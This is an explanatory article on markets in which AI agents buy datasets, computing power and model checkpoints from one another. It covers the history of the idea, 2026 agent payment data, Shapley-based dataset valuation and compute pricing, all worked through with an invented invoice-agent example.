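# Agent-to-agent markets for data, compute and model checkpoints: pricing, trade and self-improvement loops

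## What agents would trade, and how far such trade exists

In an agent-to-agent market, AI systems, each with a budget, buy from and sell to one another on behalf of people or organisations. They could trade anything digital, but datasets, computing power and trained models stand out because they can make the buyer more capable. If the added capability brings in more income, the buyer can spend that income on further purchases, which may raise its income again. Whether this loop would speed up or die out depends mostly on how much improvement a dollar buys, which in turn depends on whether the buyer can tell good products from bad.

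*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another, more or less closed off from the human economy. Parts of such an economy exist at the end of 2026. Agents hold money and make tiny payments for online services several times a second, and at least one company has opened a marketplace where agents can hire other agents. The literature on agents trading goods that could improve them goes back to 1988, but no such sale has yet been well documented.

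### Agents and the things that improve them

An agent here is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps with little human direction. It is usually a language model plus software that lets the model search the web, run code or send payments. It acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, which provides the budget and keeps the proceeds.

A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly feeding the model examples, measuring the error in its output and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Anyone who has one can run it, train it further or merge it with another model, for instance by averaging the weights of two models trained from the same earlier model.

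A dataset is a collection of examples or facts. For an agent that reads invoices, it might hold several thousand scanned invoices labeled with the correct amounts and dates. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data, could use these examples to teach the agent's model a layout it keeps misreading. An agent can also use data without any training, for example by looking up tax rates in a current list.

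Compute is computing power, which providers usually sell by the GPU-hour (one AI chip for one hour) or by the token (a word or part of a word) of model output. An agent can use compute for training, which produces a lasting improvement in the model. It can also use compute on the current task, by letting the model reason for longer or by having it read the same invoice three times and taking the majority answer. This often improves the answer, but only for that task, so the next invoice needs extra compute again.

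An agent that buys a checkpoint gets a model trained with data and compute that somebody else has already paid for. It can run the checkpoint in place of its present model or merge the checkpoint into that model.

The three goods differ a good deal as merchandise:

| | Compute | Dataset | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one party's use leave less for others? | Yes. A chip that is busy with one job cannot do another | No | No, though running it takes compute |
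| Can a buyer copy and resell it? | No copying. A buyer may be able to resell hours it has reserved | Yes, at almost no cost, unless contract or law prevents it | Yes, once the buyer holds the weights. No, if the seller only answers queries |
| Can a buyer store it? | No. An idle hour is gone, and only a right to future hours will keep | Yes, but the contents go stale | Yes, but newer models overtake it |
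| How hard is quality to see before purchase? | Fairly easy. Chip types are standard and a short test run shows the speed | Hard. Showing the data gives much of their value away | In between. A buyer can try the model on sample tasks without getting the weights, but may miss hidden flaws |

Economists call a good non-rival if one party can use it without leaving less for others. Compute is rival and perishable, like electricity or hotel rooms, so its price can swing with demand from hour to hour. Datasets and checkpoints are non-rival. The first copy may be very expensive to produce, but further copies cost almost nothing, so production cost is a poor guide to the price of a copy, and every customer is a possible competitor. Datasets are the most affected by Arrow's inspection paradox, in which a buyer cannot value information without seeing it and need not pay for it afterwards.

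The goods also depend on each other. An agent needs compute to fine-tune a model on data and to run a checkpoint. Cheaper compute should therefore raise what an agent will pay for data. It could also lower what the agent will pay for somebody else's finished model, since making its own would cost less.

### An invented example: the invoice agent

As an example with invented figures, suppose an agent processes 100,000 invoices a month and charges $0.05 for each, so it takes in $5,000. It gets 4% of them wrong and pays its customers $0.50 for each of those 4,000 errors, or $2,000. Its running costs, mostly compute, are $2,400.

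$5,000 − $2,000 − $2,400 = $600 a month

Now suppose a purchase cuts the error rate from 4% to 3%. The agent makes 1,000 fewer errors a month, which saves it $500 and nearly doubles its surplus. Assume the improvement is useful for only six months, because suppliers change their invoice layouts and better general models come out. One percentage point of accuracy is then worth 6 × $500 = $3,000, ignoring interest.

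That $3,000 is the most the agent can spend on the improvement without losing money, including any dataset it buys, the compute for fine-tuning and the testing afterwards. The limit depends on volume, so an agent with a tenth of the customers would save only $300 from the same gain in accuracy. Eliminating every error would save the original agent $2,000 a month, so no gain in accuracy could be worth more than $12,000 to it over six months.

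The surplus is also small. The agent would need five months to save $3,000, nearly as long as the improvement would last, so it would have to borrow the money or ask its principal for it. If a faulty dataset raised the error rate from 4% to 5.2%, the extra payments to customers would use up the entire $600 monthly surplus.

### Where the idea comes from

Proposals for computing markets long predate programs able to trade in them. A survey that CommerceNet cites traces the idea to the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland, who auctioned slots on a time-shared machine in 1968. Mark S. Miller of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center and K. Eric Drexler of MIT extended the idea from people bidding for computer time to programs bidding for it, in three papers published in 1988.

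In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Miller and Drexler proposed "agoric systems", named after the Greek *agora*, a marketplace. In these systems, the owners of machines charge programs for storage and processor time. Each program passes its costs on to the programs it serves and may add a royalty for its author. The human user at the end of the chain pays for everything. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Miller and Drexler argued that knowledge of what is scarce and what is urgent is spread among thousands of programmers and their programs, that no central scheduler can collect it all, and that prices can summarise it.

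Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, proposed an auction for processor time and negotiation for storage. Bids for the processor could rise automatically until they were accepted, so that no job would wait forever. Programs would pay rent for their place in memory, and the system would evict those that nobody would pay to keep. Because unused processor time can't be saved for later, the design also allowed for flexible timing. A program that needed ten minutes of processing by Friday could buy a right to ten minutes at some point before then, which should cost less than a fixed slot because the seller can fit in other customers.

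*Markets and Computation* identified a different problem with information, which does not run out. Software companies charged per copy, and a price set for heavy users shut out occasional ones. A program built from five expensive components would have to cost at least as much as all five licences together. The paper argued for charging per use instead, which works only if the customer cannot copy the software. The seller therefore has to keep it on a guarded machine and sell access over a network, or put it in tamper-resistant hardware at the customer's end. Companies that keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access by the token use the network version.

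Self-improvement was part of the scheme from early on. Miller and Drexler imagined "compilation speculators", programs that pay to make heavily used code run faster and take a share of the savings. The invoice agent makes a similar decision when it weighs the price of a dataset against six months of fewer errors. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) compares markets with biological ecosystems as ways to produce systems more competent than people could design directly.

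They also saw that below a certain transaction size, even the simplest accounting costs more than flexible prices are worth. For example, a card payment might carry a fixed fee of around thirty cents, which is far too much for a one-cent query. Cheap digital settlement got around this problem. Trade between agents also required programs with enough judgement to decide what to buy, and language models now provide at least some of that.

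### The payment counts of 2026

The best public record of agents' spending comes from x402, a payment protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It lets software attach a payment in digital dollars to an ordinary web request, and most of its payments are recorded on Base, a public blockchain. x402 had carried about 138.5 million payments on Base by the end of September 2026, according to a count that the blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis published on October 14 (Ishtiaque, 2026, *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*). The total was about 1,500 in mid-2025 (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). More than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. The typical wallet now makes its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit, compared with 73 days in late 2025.

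FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Chainalysis findings, reports over 165 million x402 payments across all blockchains, worth a modest total of just over $50 million, or an average of about thirty cents per payment.

Even much of that is not trade between independent parties. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, made between September 2025 and June 2026. In 21% of them, the money provably never left the payer's own group of linked wallets. Three wallets paid themselves some 27 million times, nearly all in a single campaign in November 2025. Another 64% of payments moved between wallets with a common funder or a similar link. Ling and colleagues do not call these fake, since a company that manages wallets for many real customers would leave the same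 pattern, but they do not count them as independent purchases either, which leaves 15%. Inflating the count is very cheap because the firms that relay the payments also cover the network fees. Reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in fees.

Ling and colleagues can only give a range for the dollar value of independent trade. The lower bound is $188,000, which sellers in Coinbase's public catalogue received from payers with no visible link to them. The upper bound is $20.3 million, the part of the total that was not provably circular. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* uses data from a different firm and excludes test payments and self-dealing. It estimates $15.0 million up to April 2026, which falls within that range.

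Payment records don't show how many of the buyers were AI agents, because a simple script on a timer leaves the same record. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) removed suspicious flows from $52.7 million of x402 payments and applied two tests to the remaining $25.6 million. The loose test accepted any payer whose payments were small and varied in amount. The strict test also required months of activity, plus either a public registration as an agent or purchases from more than one seller. The agents' share was between 0.6% and 7.5%. Hodge estimates their spending at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which fits the strict test much better than the loose one. The tests probably miss some real agents, such as an invoice agent that pays one supplier the same price every time.

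The totals are also hard to reconcile. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million payments by late June. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) then found 11.6 million on Base, worth $639,000, in 30 days of data collected in early August. Together these exceed the 138.5 million that Chainalysis reported at the end of September, so Chainalysis must be counting more narrowly. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares a reported $24 million for one 30-day period with an estimate of about $3 million from blockchain records. Machine payments are growing, but any single figure for that growth deserves little trust.

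### What the money buys, and from whom

Most identifiable purchases are services that agents need for their current task. According to FintecDaily, the largest category is model inference, or paying to run somebody else's model, at perhaps two cents for an answer and eight for a piece of code. Data and search services come next, such as market prices, news summaries and searches of academic papers. Agents also buy automated security checks of code, and wallets in China account for about 90% of that activity. a16z crypto gives the example of Firecrawl, which charges one cent per query to extract the contents of web pages.

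In these trades, agents buy from businesses that are run by people and also serve human customers. An agent that pays for a stronger model's help is more capable for as long as the answer is useful, but its own weights don't change, so it has to pay again for the next hard question.

Trade between agents is newer, and companies have been building for it ahead of demand. In June 2026 the crypto exchange OKX opened OKX.AI, a marketplace where agents hire and pay one another, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). Mastercard had launched a service for payments between agents earlier that month. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) gives the example of a merchant's agent that sets up an online shop by buying a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registered agent identities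 in August, but a registered agent doesn't necessarily trade. In the 30 days they studied, they found 16,892 buying addresses and 84,314 selling ones, or about five sellers for every buyer.

The payment record shows little sign of agents trading among themselves. If agents bought from each other and sold what they made from those purchases, money would pass through chains of wallets and sometimes flow back, but Ling and colleagues found almost none of this. Money runs one way, from a fleet of paying wallets to a central one, and the big recipients share hardly any customers. Ordinary shops would produce a similar pattern, so the finding is evidence against trade between agents, but not against agents buying from shops. Sellers also seem to earn little. Coinbase's catalogue listed over 25,000 paid resources on Base in June 2026, but they had only 811 distinct recipients among them, of whom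 249 had ever earned as much as $10.

Agents could also buy training inputs, such as data, compute or weights, to change their own models. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Where AI meets blockchain* lists small crypto-token markets that sell GPU time, model inference and training data, and a token's holder doesn't have to be human. Hyperbolic, a company that rents out computing power, advertises that agents can now "train and fine-tune themselves" with compute they acquire on their own, but this is a vendor's description of what its tools allow. The payment studies and company announcements don't document any case of an agent buying a dataset, GPU time or a checkpoint to improve its own model.

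A FintecDaily report comes close to documenting such trade. It notes that payments above one dollar grew from 49% to 95% of the value of x402 payments in about a year, and attributes the shift to agents renting GPUs by the hour and buying datasets in bulk, but it names no buyer, seller or transaction. Large sums moving in loops could instead account for much of the change, since the provably circular payments that Ling and colleagues identified make up 21% of the number of payments but 54% of the value.

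The lack of a record is weak evidence that such trade isn't happening. An agent that rents GPUs with its principal's credit card leaves no public trace, and a payment to a web-scraping service looks the same whether the results answer a question or go into a training set. But if agents make such purchases through x402, Hodge's figures imply that the total is small. A single purchase of $3,000, the invented ceiling for the invoice agent, would equal between a quarter and three fifths of what all the agents he identified spend in a month.

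## Working out what a dataset is worth to a buyer

The same dataset can be worth thousands of dollars to one agent and nothing to another, since its value depends on what the buyer's model still gets wrong and how much those mistakes cost. To find the most it should pay, an agent estimates how much the data would improve its performance, converts that improvement into money and subtracts the cost of training on the data. The agent also has to account for the data it already owns, because a new dataset often repeats some of it.

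### From accuracy to a maximum price

Suppose, again with invented figures, that sellers offer the invoice agent two sets of labeled invoices, A and B. Fine-tuning on A alone would raise its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, on B alone by 0.6 points, and on both together by 1.0 point. The combined gain is less than the sum of the separate gains, 1.4 points, because some invoice layouts appear in both sets.

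One point is worth $3,000 to this agent over six months, so A's 0.8-point gain is worth $2,400. Fine-tuning costs $300 in compute, so the agent should pay at most $2,100 for A. By the same calculation, it should pay at most $1,500 for B if it buys only B.

The marginal value of a dataset is the value it adds to the data a buyer already has. Once the agent has A, B adds only 0.2 points, so B's marginal value is $600. If the agent has already trained on A and needs another $300 run to use B, it should pay no more than the remaining $300 for B.

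An agent with a tenth of the customers would save only $240 with A, which is less than it would spend on compute, so it should turn A down even if A were free.

Human buyers of training data seem to reason in much the same way. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), a study of data markets and data law, reports fieldwork showing that they start with a small dataset, check that it is usable and improves their model, and only then buy more. Additional data is worth less to them the more they already have. Data on rare cases is an exception, so medical data from a leading hospital can keep a high marginal value even for a buyer that already has plenty.

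In an experiment in *Rethinking Data Value* (2025), an organisation buys product ratings over 30 rounds to fine-tune a language model that answers consumer surveys in place of people. In each round it picks one of three datasets, trains the model on it and starts the next round from the new checkpoint. Each purchase therefore changes what later datasets are worth, so a price list drawn up at the start would soon be wrong.

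### Dividing the credit among sellers

A buyer can use marginal value to decide whether to add one more dataset. It is less useful for dividing one payment among several sellers, because each seller's share then depends on the order in which the buyer adds the datasets. If the invoice agent adds A before B, A gets credit for 0.8 points and B for 0.2. If it adds B first, B gets 0.6 and A gets 0.4.

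The Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, is a dataset's average contribution over all possible orders:

| | Points added if first | Points added if second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Dataset B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

For *n* datasets, the Shapley value of dataset *i* is

φ(i) = Σ ( s! × (n − s − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of datasets that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. Here *s* is the number of datasets in S, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained on S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the datasets in S come before *i*. With two datasets, each fraction is one half, so the formula gives the averages in the table.

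Shapley values always add up to the total gain, in this case 1.0 point. Datasets that contribute equally get equal shares, and a dataset that never helps gets nothing. The method therefore appeals to a platform that pools data from many owners, charges the buyer for the resulting model and has to pay the owners.

The shares of $1,800 for A and $1,200 for B would mislead a buyer that makes one purchase at a time. An agent that already had A and paid $1,200 for B would lose at least $600.

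Sellers can also increase their shares by copying their data, a problem that *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) analyses. Suppose B's owner lists the same invoices again under another name. The copy adds nothing to the model, but A comes first in a third of the orders instead of half. A's share falls from 0.6 to about 0.53 points, and B's owner's total rises from 0.4 to about 0.47. With enough copies, that total would approach 0.6.

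### Estimates that need fewer training runs

Calculating exact Shapley values for n datasets requires training a separate model on every combination of them, or 2ⁿ − 1 training runs. Nine datasets need 511 runs, and twenty need more than a million. At $300 a run, valuing nine datasets exactly would cost the invoice agent $153,300, but even perfect accuracy would be worth only $12,000 to it.

The usual shortcut is to sample some of the orders. The method in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) draws 64 random orders, adds the data sources one by one in each, and averages the gain from each source. It measures the gains on small stand-in models and stores each result in case the same combination comes up again. For twenty sources, this takes at most about 1,200 runs. The original Data Shapley method, which values single training examples, can also stop partway through an order, because each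 addition tends to matter less as the training set grows (*Fast-DataShapley*, 2025).

*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires training only one model per source. It applies to preference data, in which each example pairs a better response with a worse one to the same prompt. The method trains the base model on each source separately and measures how far each source shifts the log-probability of a given response. Adding the shifts for any combination of sources predicts how a model trained on that combination would rate the response.

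The sum is exact only if training is perfect. Tamine and colleagues tested the predictions against real training by training models from four families on some of the combinations. The predictions were off by at most twice the difference caused by retraining the same model with a different random seed. That is accurate enough to tell a valuable source from a useless one, but perhaps not to distinguish two similar sources. The shortcut also doesn't apply to ordinary fine-tuning on labeled invoices, which uses a different training objective.

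The values also depend on the measure used. Tamine and colleagues scored responses with three reward models, which are trained to judge quality. The valuations broadly agreed, but under one of the three models, two of the nine sources had values distinct from the rest. An invoice agent has a simpler measure, since every error costs it $0.50.

Other methods avoid most of the training. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes one that trains a simple classifier on a language model's internal representations, computes Shapley values for the classifier and transfers them to the language model. The survey also covers scores that need no training. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (2026) is closer to a buyer's problem because it ranks whole datasets for a buyer that has a particular task and a fixed budget, and must take or leave each dataset. The scores can be estimated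 from a limited sample of each dataset, so a buyer may not need to see all the data before buying.

A high Shapley value is not enough reason to buy an example. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) reports experiments on models ranging from logistic regression to the language model Llama-2-7B, in which choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values gave substantially worse results than NASH, another selection method. Two near-identical examples get near-identical Shapley values, so both can rank at the top even though the second adds almost nothing.

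### Do small tests predict full-scale gains?

Most of these methods save money by testing data on a small model, or proxy, and assuming a larger model will respond the same way. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, tested that assumption on 23 recipes for mixing and filtering training text. They trained proxies of 70 to 125 million parameters on each recipe, then trained larger models with settings tuned separately for each one, as a company would.

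With ordinary settings, the proxies often ranked the recipes in the wrong order, with a rank correlation to the larger models below 0.75 (1 would mean the same order). A slight change in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, could reverse which of two datasets looked better. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth or a hundredth of its usual value raised the correlation above 0.92. According to Wang and colleagues, with tiny steps the result depends mainly on whether the training data pushes the weights in a direction that also helps on the test data. Larger steps bring in other effects that vary between datasets.

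Other results are encouraging. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) used proxies of various sizes to choose training data for a model with 760 million parameters. The chosen data beat random data at every proxy size, and the advantage didn't shrink until the proxy used only a quarter of the large model's compute. *FLUX* (2026) compares three web-text datasets, which ranked in the same order on an average of nine benchmarks for models with 530 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Ranking three datasets is an easy test, though, and the paper's own dataset won.

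How well proxies work also depends on the task. *DataDecide* (2025) is a collection of models in 14 sizes, trained on 25 text datasets to test how well small models predict which data is best for a model with a billion parameters. Small experiments needed much less compute to predict results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage. For some tasks, such as questions about social situations, even the larger proxies predicted poorly.

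Purchased data is often scarce, so a trainer may repeat a small, high-quality dataset many times. This repetition harms large models more than small ones. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), small models trained on a limited pool of documents improved as expected, while larger ones fell increasingly short of what they would have achieved with unlimited fresh text. A buyer that looked only at the small models would have overestimated the data's value for training larger ones.

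The best number of repetitions also depends on model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 passes through Wikipedia-based text than with 24, but at 80 million parameters 24 passes were clearly better. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) examines whether such a discrepancy explains why the results of small data-mixture experiments so often fail to hold at larger scales. If it does, a test should match the planned amount of repetition as well as the planned mixture.

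The formula in *InfoLaw* (2026) predicts a model's overall loss, the standard measure of how badly it predicts text, from data quality, repetition and model size. In a check on a second web dataset, its predictions for larger runs had an average error of 0.24%. But even an error that small can be large compared with the difference that one purchased dataset makes to the loss.

Most of this evidence comes from training language models from scratch, and much of it is about rankings. An agent that has to name a price also needs to know the size of the gain. If A turns out to add 0.6 points instead of 0.8, the agent's maximum price drops from $2,100 to $1,500, even if A is still the best dataset on offer. Unlike a company planning a huge training run, the invoice agent can test a sample on the same model it means to improve, so it only has to extrapolate from the sample to the full dataset. Because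 of diminishing returns, it shouldn't expect ten times the gain from ten times the data.

### Selling the same data many times

Since extra copies cost a dataset's owner almost nothing, the most profitable price depends on how many buyers there are and what each would pay. Suppose A's only potential buyers are the invoice agent, which would pay up to $2,100, and four agents with half its volume, which would each pay up to $900. The owner could sell one copy at $2,100, or five at $900 for a total of $4,500.

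The seller would earn more, up to $5,700, if it could charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay. Since it doesn't know those amounts, it can offer several versions, perhaps a full dataset and a cheaper one with fewer layouts, and let buyers choose. It has to price the versions so that nobody can assemble the full dataset for less by combining cheaper ones.

*Selling Training Data* (2026) works out such a menu for a single seller whose customers already have private data. Only the customer knows how good a model its own data can produce. The customer also decides how to combine the purchased data with its own, and can give its own data less weight when the two lead to different predictions. A customer with good data can therefore act like one with poor data, and the seller has to account for this when designing the menu.

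Exclusive rights cost more because the buyer has to compensate the owner for lost sales to others. In the example, A's owner would want at least $4,500 for them, while A's accuracy gain is worth only $2,100 to the invoice agent after compute costs. Exclusivity would therefore be worth buying only if the agent expected at least $2,400 in extra profit from keeping A away from its rivals.

That is possible if they compete for the same customers. Economists call the effect of one buyer's purchase on another buyer an externality, and *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) notes that in data markets this effect can be good or bad. Partners may gain when they hold the same data, while competitors usually lose. If the invoice agent's rivals also bought A and passed their savings on to customers, the agent might have to cut its own price by 0.4 cents an invoice. That would cost it $400 a month, the same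 amount A saves it. The agent would still want A, because otherwise it would face the price cut without the savings.

According to *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (2023), real data markets usually don't guarantee a buyer exclusive ownership. Such a guarantee would be hard to enforce, since any earlier customer may have a copy to resell.

Externalities also arise between sellers, because one owner's data can reveal much of what another has to sell. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models this for personal data. A platform offers to buy records from users who value their privacy, and each user's price just covers her own loss of privacy. If other people's records have already revealed most of her information, she has little privacy left to lose and will accept a low price.

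Suppose two users each value complete privacy at *v*. Records are noisy, so one record alone reveals half the information about its owner, and she wants *v*/2 for it. If the users are almost perfectly correlated and both sell, each accepts about *v*/6. The platform then pays about *v*/3 for both records, less than the *v*/2 it would have paid for one.

Such low prices can lead to too much selling. Users who care little about privacy sell their data, which exposes similar users who care a lot, and some of these then sell too because their privacy is already lost. Acemoglu and colleagues derive conditions under which closing the market would leave people better off on the whole. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could transform each user's data before the sale so that it no longer reveals anything about other people.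 The same concern applies to a supplier that sells its invoices, because they reveal what its customers buy.

The owners of A and B face a version of the same effect. Neither minds giving up privacy, but each weakens the other's bargaining position because the buyer can threaten to buy only one dataset. If the invoice agent can train on both in a single $300 run, they are worth $2,700 to it together. B alone is worth $1,500, so A's owner can charge only the difference, $1,200. B's owner can likewise charge only $600. The agent pays $1,800 and keeps $900 of the value, whereas a single owner of both could have charged the full $2,700. Owners of similar data therefore have a reason to merge, or to sell before the others do.

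### Experiments with agents that trade data

Research on agents that buy each other's data for training predates current language-model agents. *Machine Learning Data Market Based on Multiagent Systems* (Baghcheband, Soares and Reis, 2024) describes a market where each agent trains on its own data plus whatever it buys from the others. In *UxV-DPN* (2025), the same researchers tested a way of setting prices in this market. They gave five agents budgets of 1,000 units each and ran the market for ten rounds on each of 48 public datasets.

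In each round, a seller estimates the value of a batch of data with a Shapley-based method and sets a price that rises as the seller's budget runs down. The buyer calculates its own price from that value, its current accuracy and the share of its budget that remains. It accepts if its price is at least as high as the seller's. If the two prices are more than 25% apart, it walks away. Otherwise, it makes a counter-offer.

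Trading under these rules raised accuracy by about 5% compared with no trade. A simpler system, in which buyers paid the asking price whenever they could afford it, raised it by about 6% but cost nearly twice as much. An agent that weighed gains against prices could reasonably have gone without the small extra gain.

The experiment leaves out the hardest parts of valuation. The buyer bases its price on a value the seller calculated with its own model. The buyer has to trust that figure, which doesn't reflect what the buyer already has. Training takes almost no computation, because the agents use a simple method that compares each new case with stored examples. Better accuracy brings in no income, so the experiment can't show whether data earns back its price. *CNP-MLDM*, a short paper on the same market, adds a partial remedy. The buyer retrains and checks its accuracy after each purchase,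 and can put sellers whose data helped on a list of trusted suppliers.

*LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces* (Sashihara, Fujita and colleagues, November 2025) describes a simulated market in which language models played the buyers and sellers. Each buyer had a budget and a goal in plain language, such as finding out which statistics predict basketball wins. Buyers could plan, search, buy, analyse, wait or leave. Sellers could add or update datasets, change prices, wait or leave. The market started with 10 buyers and 5 sellers, and more could join as trade picked up. After 40 steps, 1,149 buyers and 1,144 sellers had taken part and made 3,014 trades.

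Sashihara and colleagues compared the outcome with 6,826 real transactions on Ocean Protocol, a blockchain-based data marketplace. Sales were similarly concentrated in a few datasets. The best seller, a set of air-quality and weather data, sold 192 times, while about two thirds of the sellers sold nothing. The simulated buyers behaved less realistically. They hardly ever bought an updated version of the same dataset, and none made more than 10 purchases, while some real customers made over 500. Busy periods also lasted much longer than in the real market.

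This simulation is better evidence about how language models shop than about whether they can price data. Its datasets had no contents, only a name, a description, column headings, tags, a price and a note on how often the data changed. No agent trained a model on what it bought, so buyers could judge whether a dataset sounded relevant but never found out whether it was worth the money. Sellers had instructions to do nothing unless they had a special reason to act, and by the end they did nothing almost 80% of the time.

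### Scientific data and the price of failure

The most detailed proposal for a data market between AI agents is for science. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that AI can generate hypotheses very cheaply, while laboratory experiments remain slow and expensive. Companies keep much of their experimental data private, so an AI scientist with access only to public data may waste money on an experiment that has already failed elsewhere.

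Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind would ideally price each query by how much it reduces the buyer's uncertainty about a particular research question, but they acknowledge that this is very hard to calculate in advance. Shapley values and similar measures could help when a buyer wants data to train a model, but only if an agent can compute them before it pays. But many AI scientists may just read a summary of the data or run an analysis for the task at hand, without training on it.

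Royalties could reduce the need to estimate a dataset's value before buying it. If an agent bought a drug company's old test results and later found a patentable treatment, an automated contract would send the company a share of the revenue. The buyer would pay less for data that proves useless. The contract would have to name someone to settle disputes over how much the old results contributed. The most sensitive records, such as genomes and patient files, would stay with their owner, whose agents would run the analysis and return only the result.

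The proposal also prices negative results, meaning those from experiments that found no effect. Scientists often don't publish these, partly because writing them up takes time and earns little credit. A negative result can be worth up to the cost of the experiment it makes unnecessary, multiplied by the chance that the buyer would have run it. If the invoice agent were certain to spend $300 on fine-tuning with a free dataset, reliable evidence that the dataset doesn't help would be worth up to $300.

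Experimental results are hard to sell because the main finding may be all the buyer needs. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a registry in which laboratories record coded fingerprints of the experiments they have run, without the outcomes. An agent planning an experiment submits that experiment's fingerprint. If it matches one in the registry, the agent can set aside part of its budget to unlock the earlier data. The system would work only if laboratories described their experiments in a standard way, since a difference in units could hide a match.

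Paying for failures also encourages people to produce them. An agent could run pointless experiments that others are likely to look up, or invent failures to put rivals off a promising idea. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore make sellers put down a deposit proportional to their asking price, and lose it if an audit found that the result was fake or produced just for the payment. They concede that this favours rich institutions, which can afford to tie up money for long periods. Honest failures can also mislead, because a contaminated sample or a faulty instrument may have caused them. A buyer should therefore pay more for a result that comes with full records of the materials, equipment and conditions.

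## Pricing computing power

Unlike copies of a dataset, GPU-hours are limited and can't be stored, so it makes sense for a chip's owner to sell an idle hour at any price that covers the extra electricity. Once every chip is busy, the price must rise until some buyers drop out or wait.

*Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (2026) calculates what one more request to an AI model should cost in a system that schedules electricity and computing together. Apart from network costs, the price covers energy at the local rate, the site's power limit and GPU time. The charges for the power limit and GPU time are zero when the site has spare power and GPU capacity, so the same request can be cheap at night in one region and expensive at noon in another.

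The market price also matters to companies that own their chips, because they could rent them out. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (November 2026) puts the spot price (the price for immediate use) of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, at $2.40 an hour. At that price, a company would earn more by renting out the chip than by using it for an internal job worth $2 an hour.

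### From a posted price to the cost of a job

An agent can buy computing power by the hour, renting a chip to run its own model, or by the token from a provider. To compare the two prices, it needs to know how many tokens the chip would produce. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chip rented at $2 an hour generates 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour. If the chip is always busy, a million tokens cost about $0.56. If it is idle half the time, they cost $1.11. An agent that could buy the same tokens from a provider at $0.80 per million should rent the chip only if it can keep the chip busy at least about 70% of the time.

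Tokens are an awkward unit for comparing providers, because different models split the same text into different numbers of them. Sarantinos (2026), in *The Graded Kilobyte*, suggests charging per kilobyte of output after compressing it with a standard program. Anyone could repeat the measurement, and padding would earn the seller little, since repetitive text compresses well. Input would be free. Sarantinos, whose company Veltisto works on such a market, accepts that a very long prompt with a one-word answer would bring in less than it costs to serve, and expects sellers to set their average rate high enough to cover the loss. The invoice agent sends whole pages and gets back a few numbers, so other customers would subsidise it.

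Neither unit measures whether the answer is right. A model that costs one cent less per invoice but misreads an extra 2% of them saves the agent nothing, because each error costs it $0.50.

The $300 assumed so far for fine-tuning the agent's own model covers 150 GPU-hours on a reference chip, at an invented price of $2 an hour. If another chip also costs $2 an hour but runs this job at 80% of the reference speed, the agent needs 187.5 hours and pays $375. The slower chip therefore costs $2 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 for the work the reference chip does in an hour.

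The agent can't get that 80% from a data sheet. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons why chips deliver less than their rated capacity: chips that work together lose time exchanging data, hot chips slow down, parts fail, and other customers' jobs compete for the same machine. Sellers may also exaggerate. In the paper, ratings projected from data sheets differed from ratings calibrated in practice by about 10% for Nvidia's H200 and 74% for AMD's MI300X. The exact gaps deserve some caution, because Li and colleagues work for a company that is building its own metering system, and outsiders can't reproduce the calibrated ratings from data sheets. A buyer can avoid the problem by timing a small piece of its own job on each chip. No discount can make up for some differences, such as too little memory for the model.

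The agent next chooses between on-demand and interruptible capacity. On-demand capacity costs the full rate and normally runs until the customer stops it. Interruptible capacity is cheaper, but the provider can take the chip back for another customer. The agent then has to restart from its last saved checkpoint and redo whatever came after. If interruptible capacity costs a hypothetical $1.40 an hour and the agent redoes 20% of the work, the run takes 180 hours and costs $252. Interruptible capacity would remain cheaper until the agent had to redo about 43% of the work.

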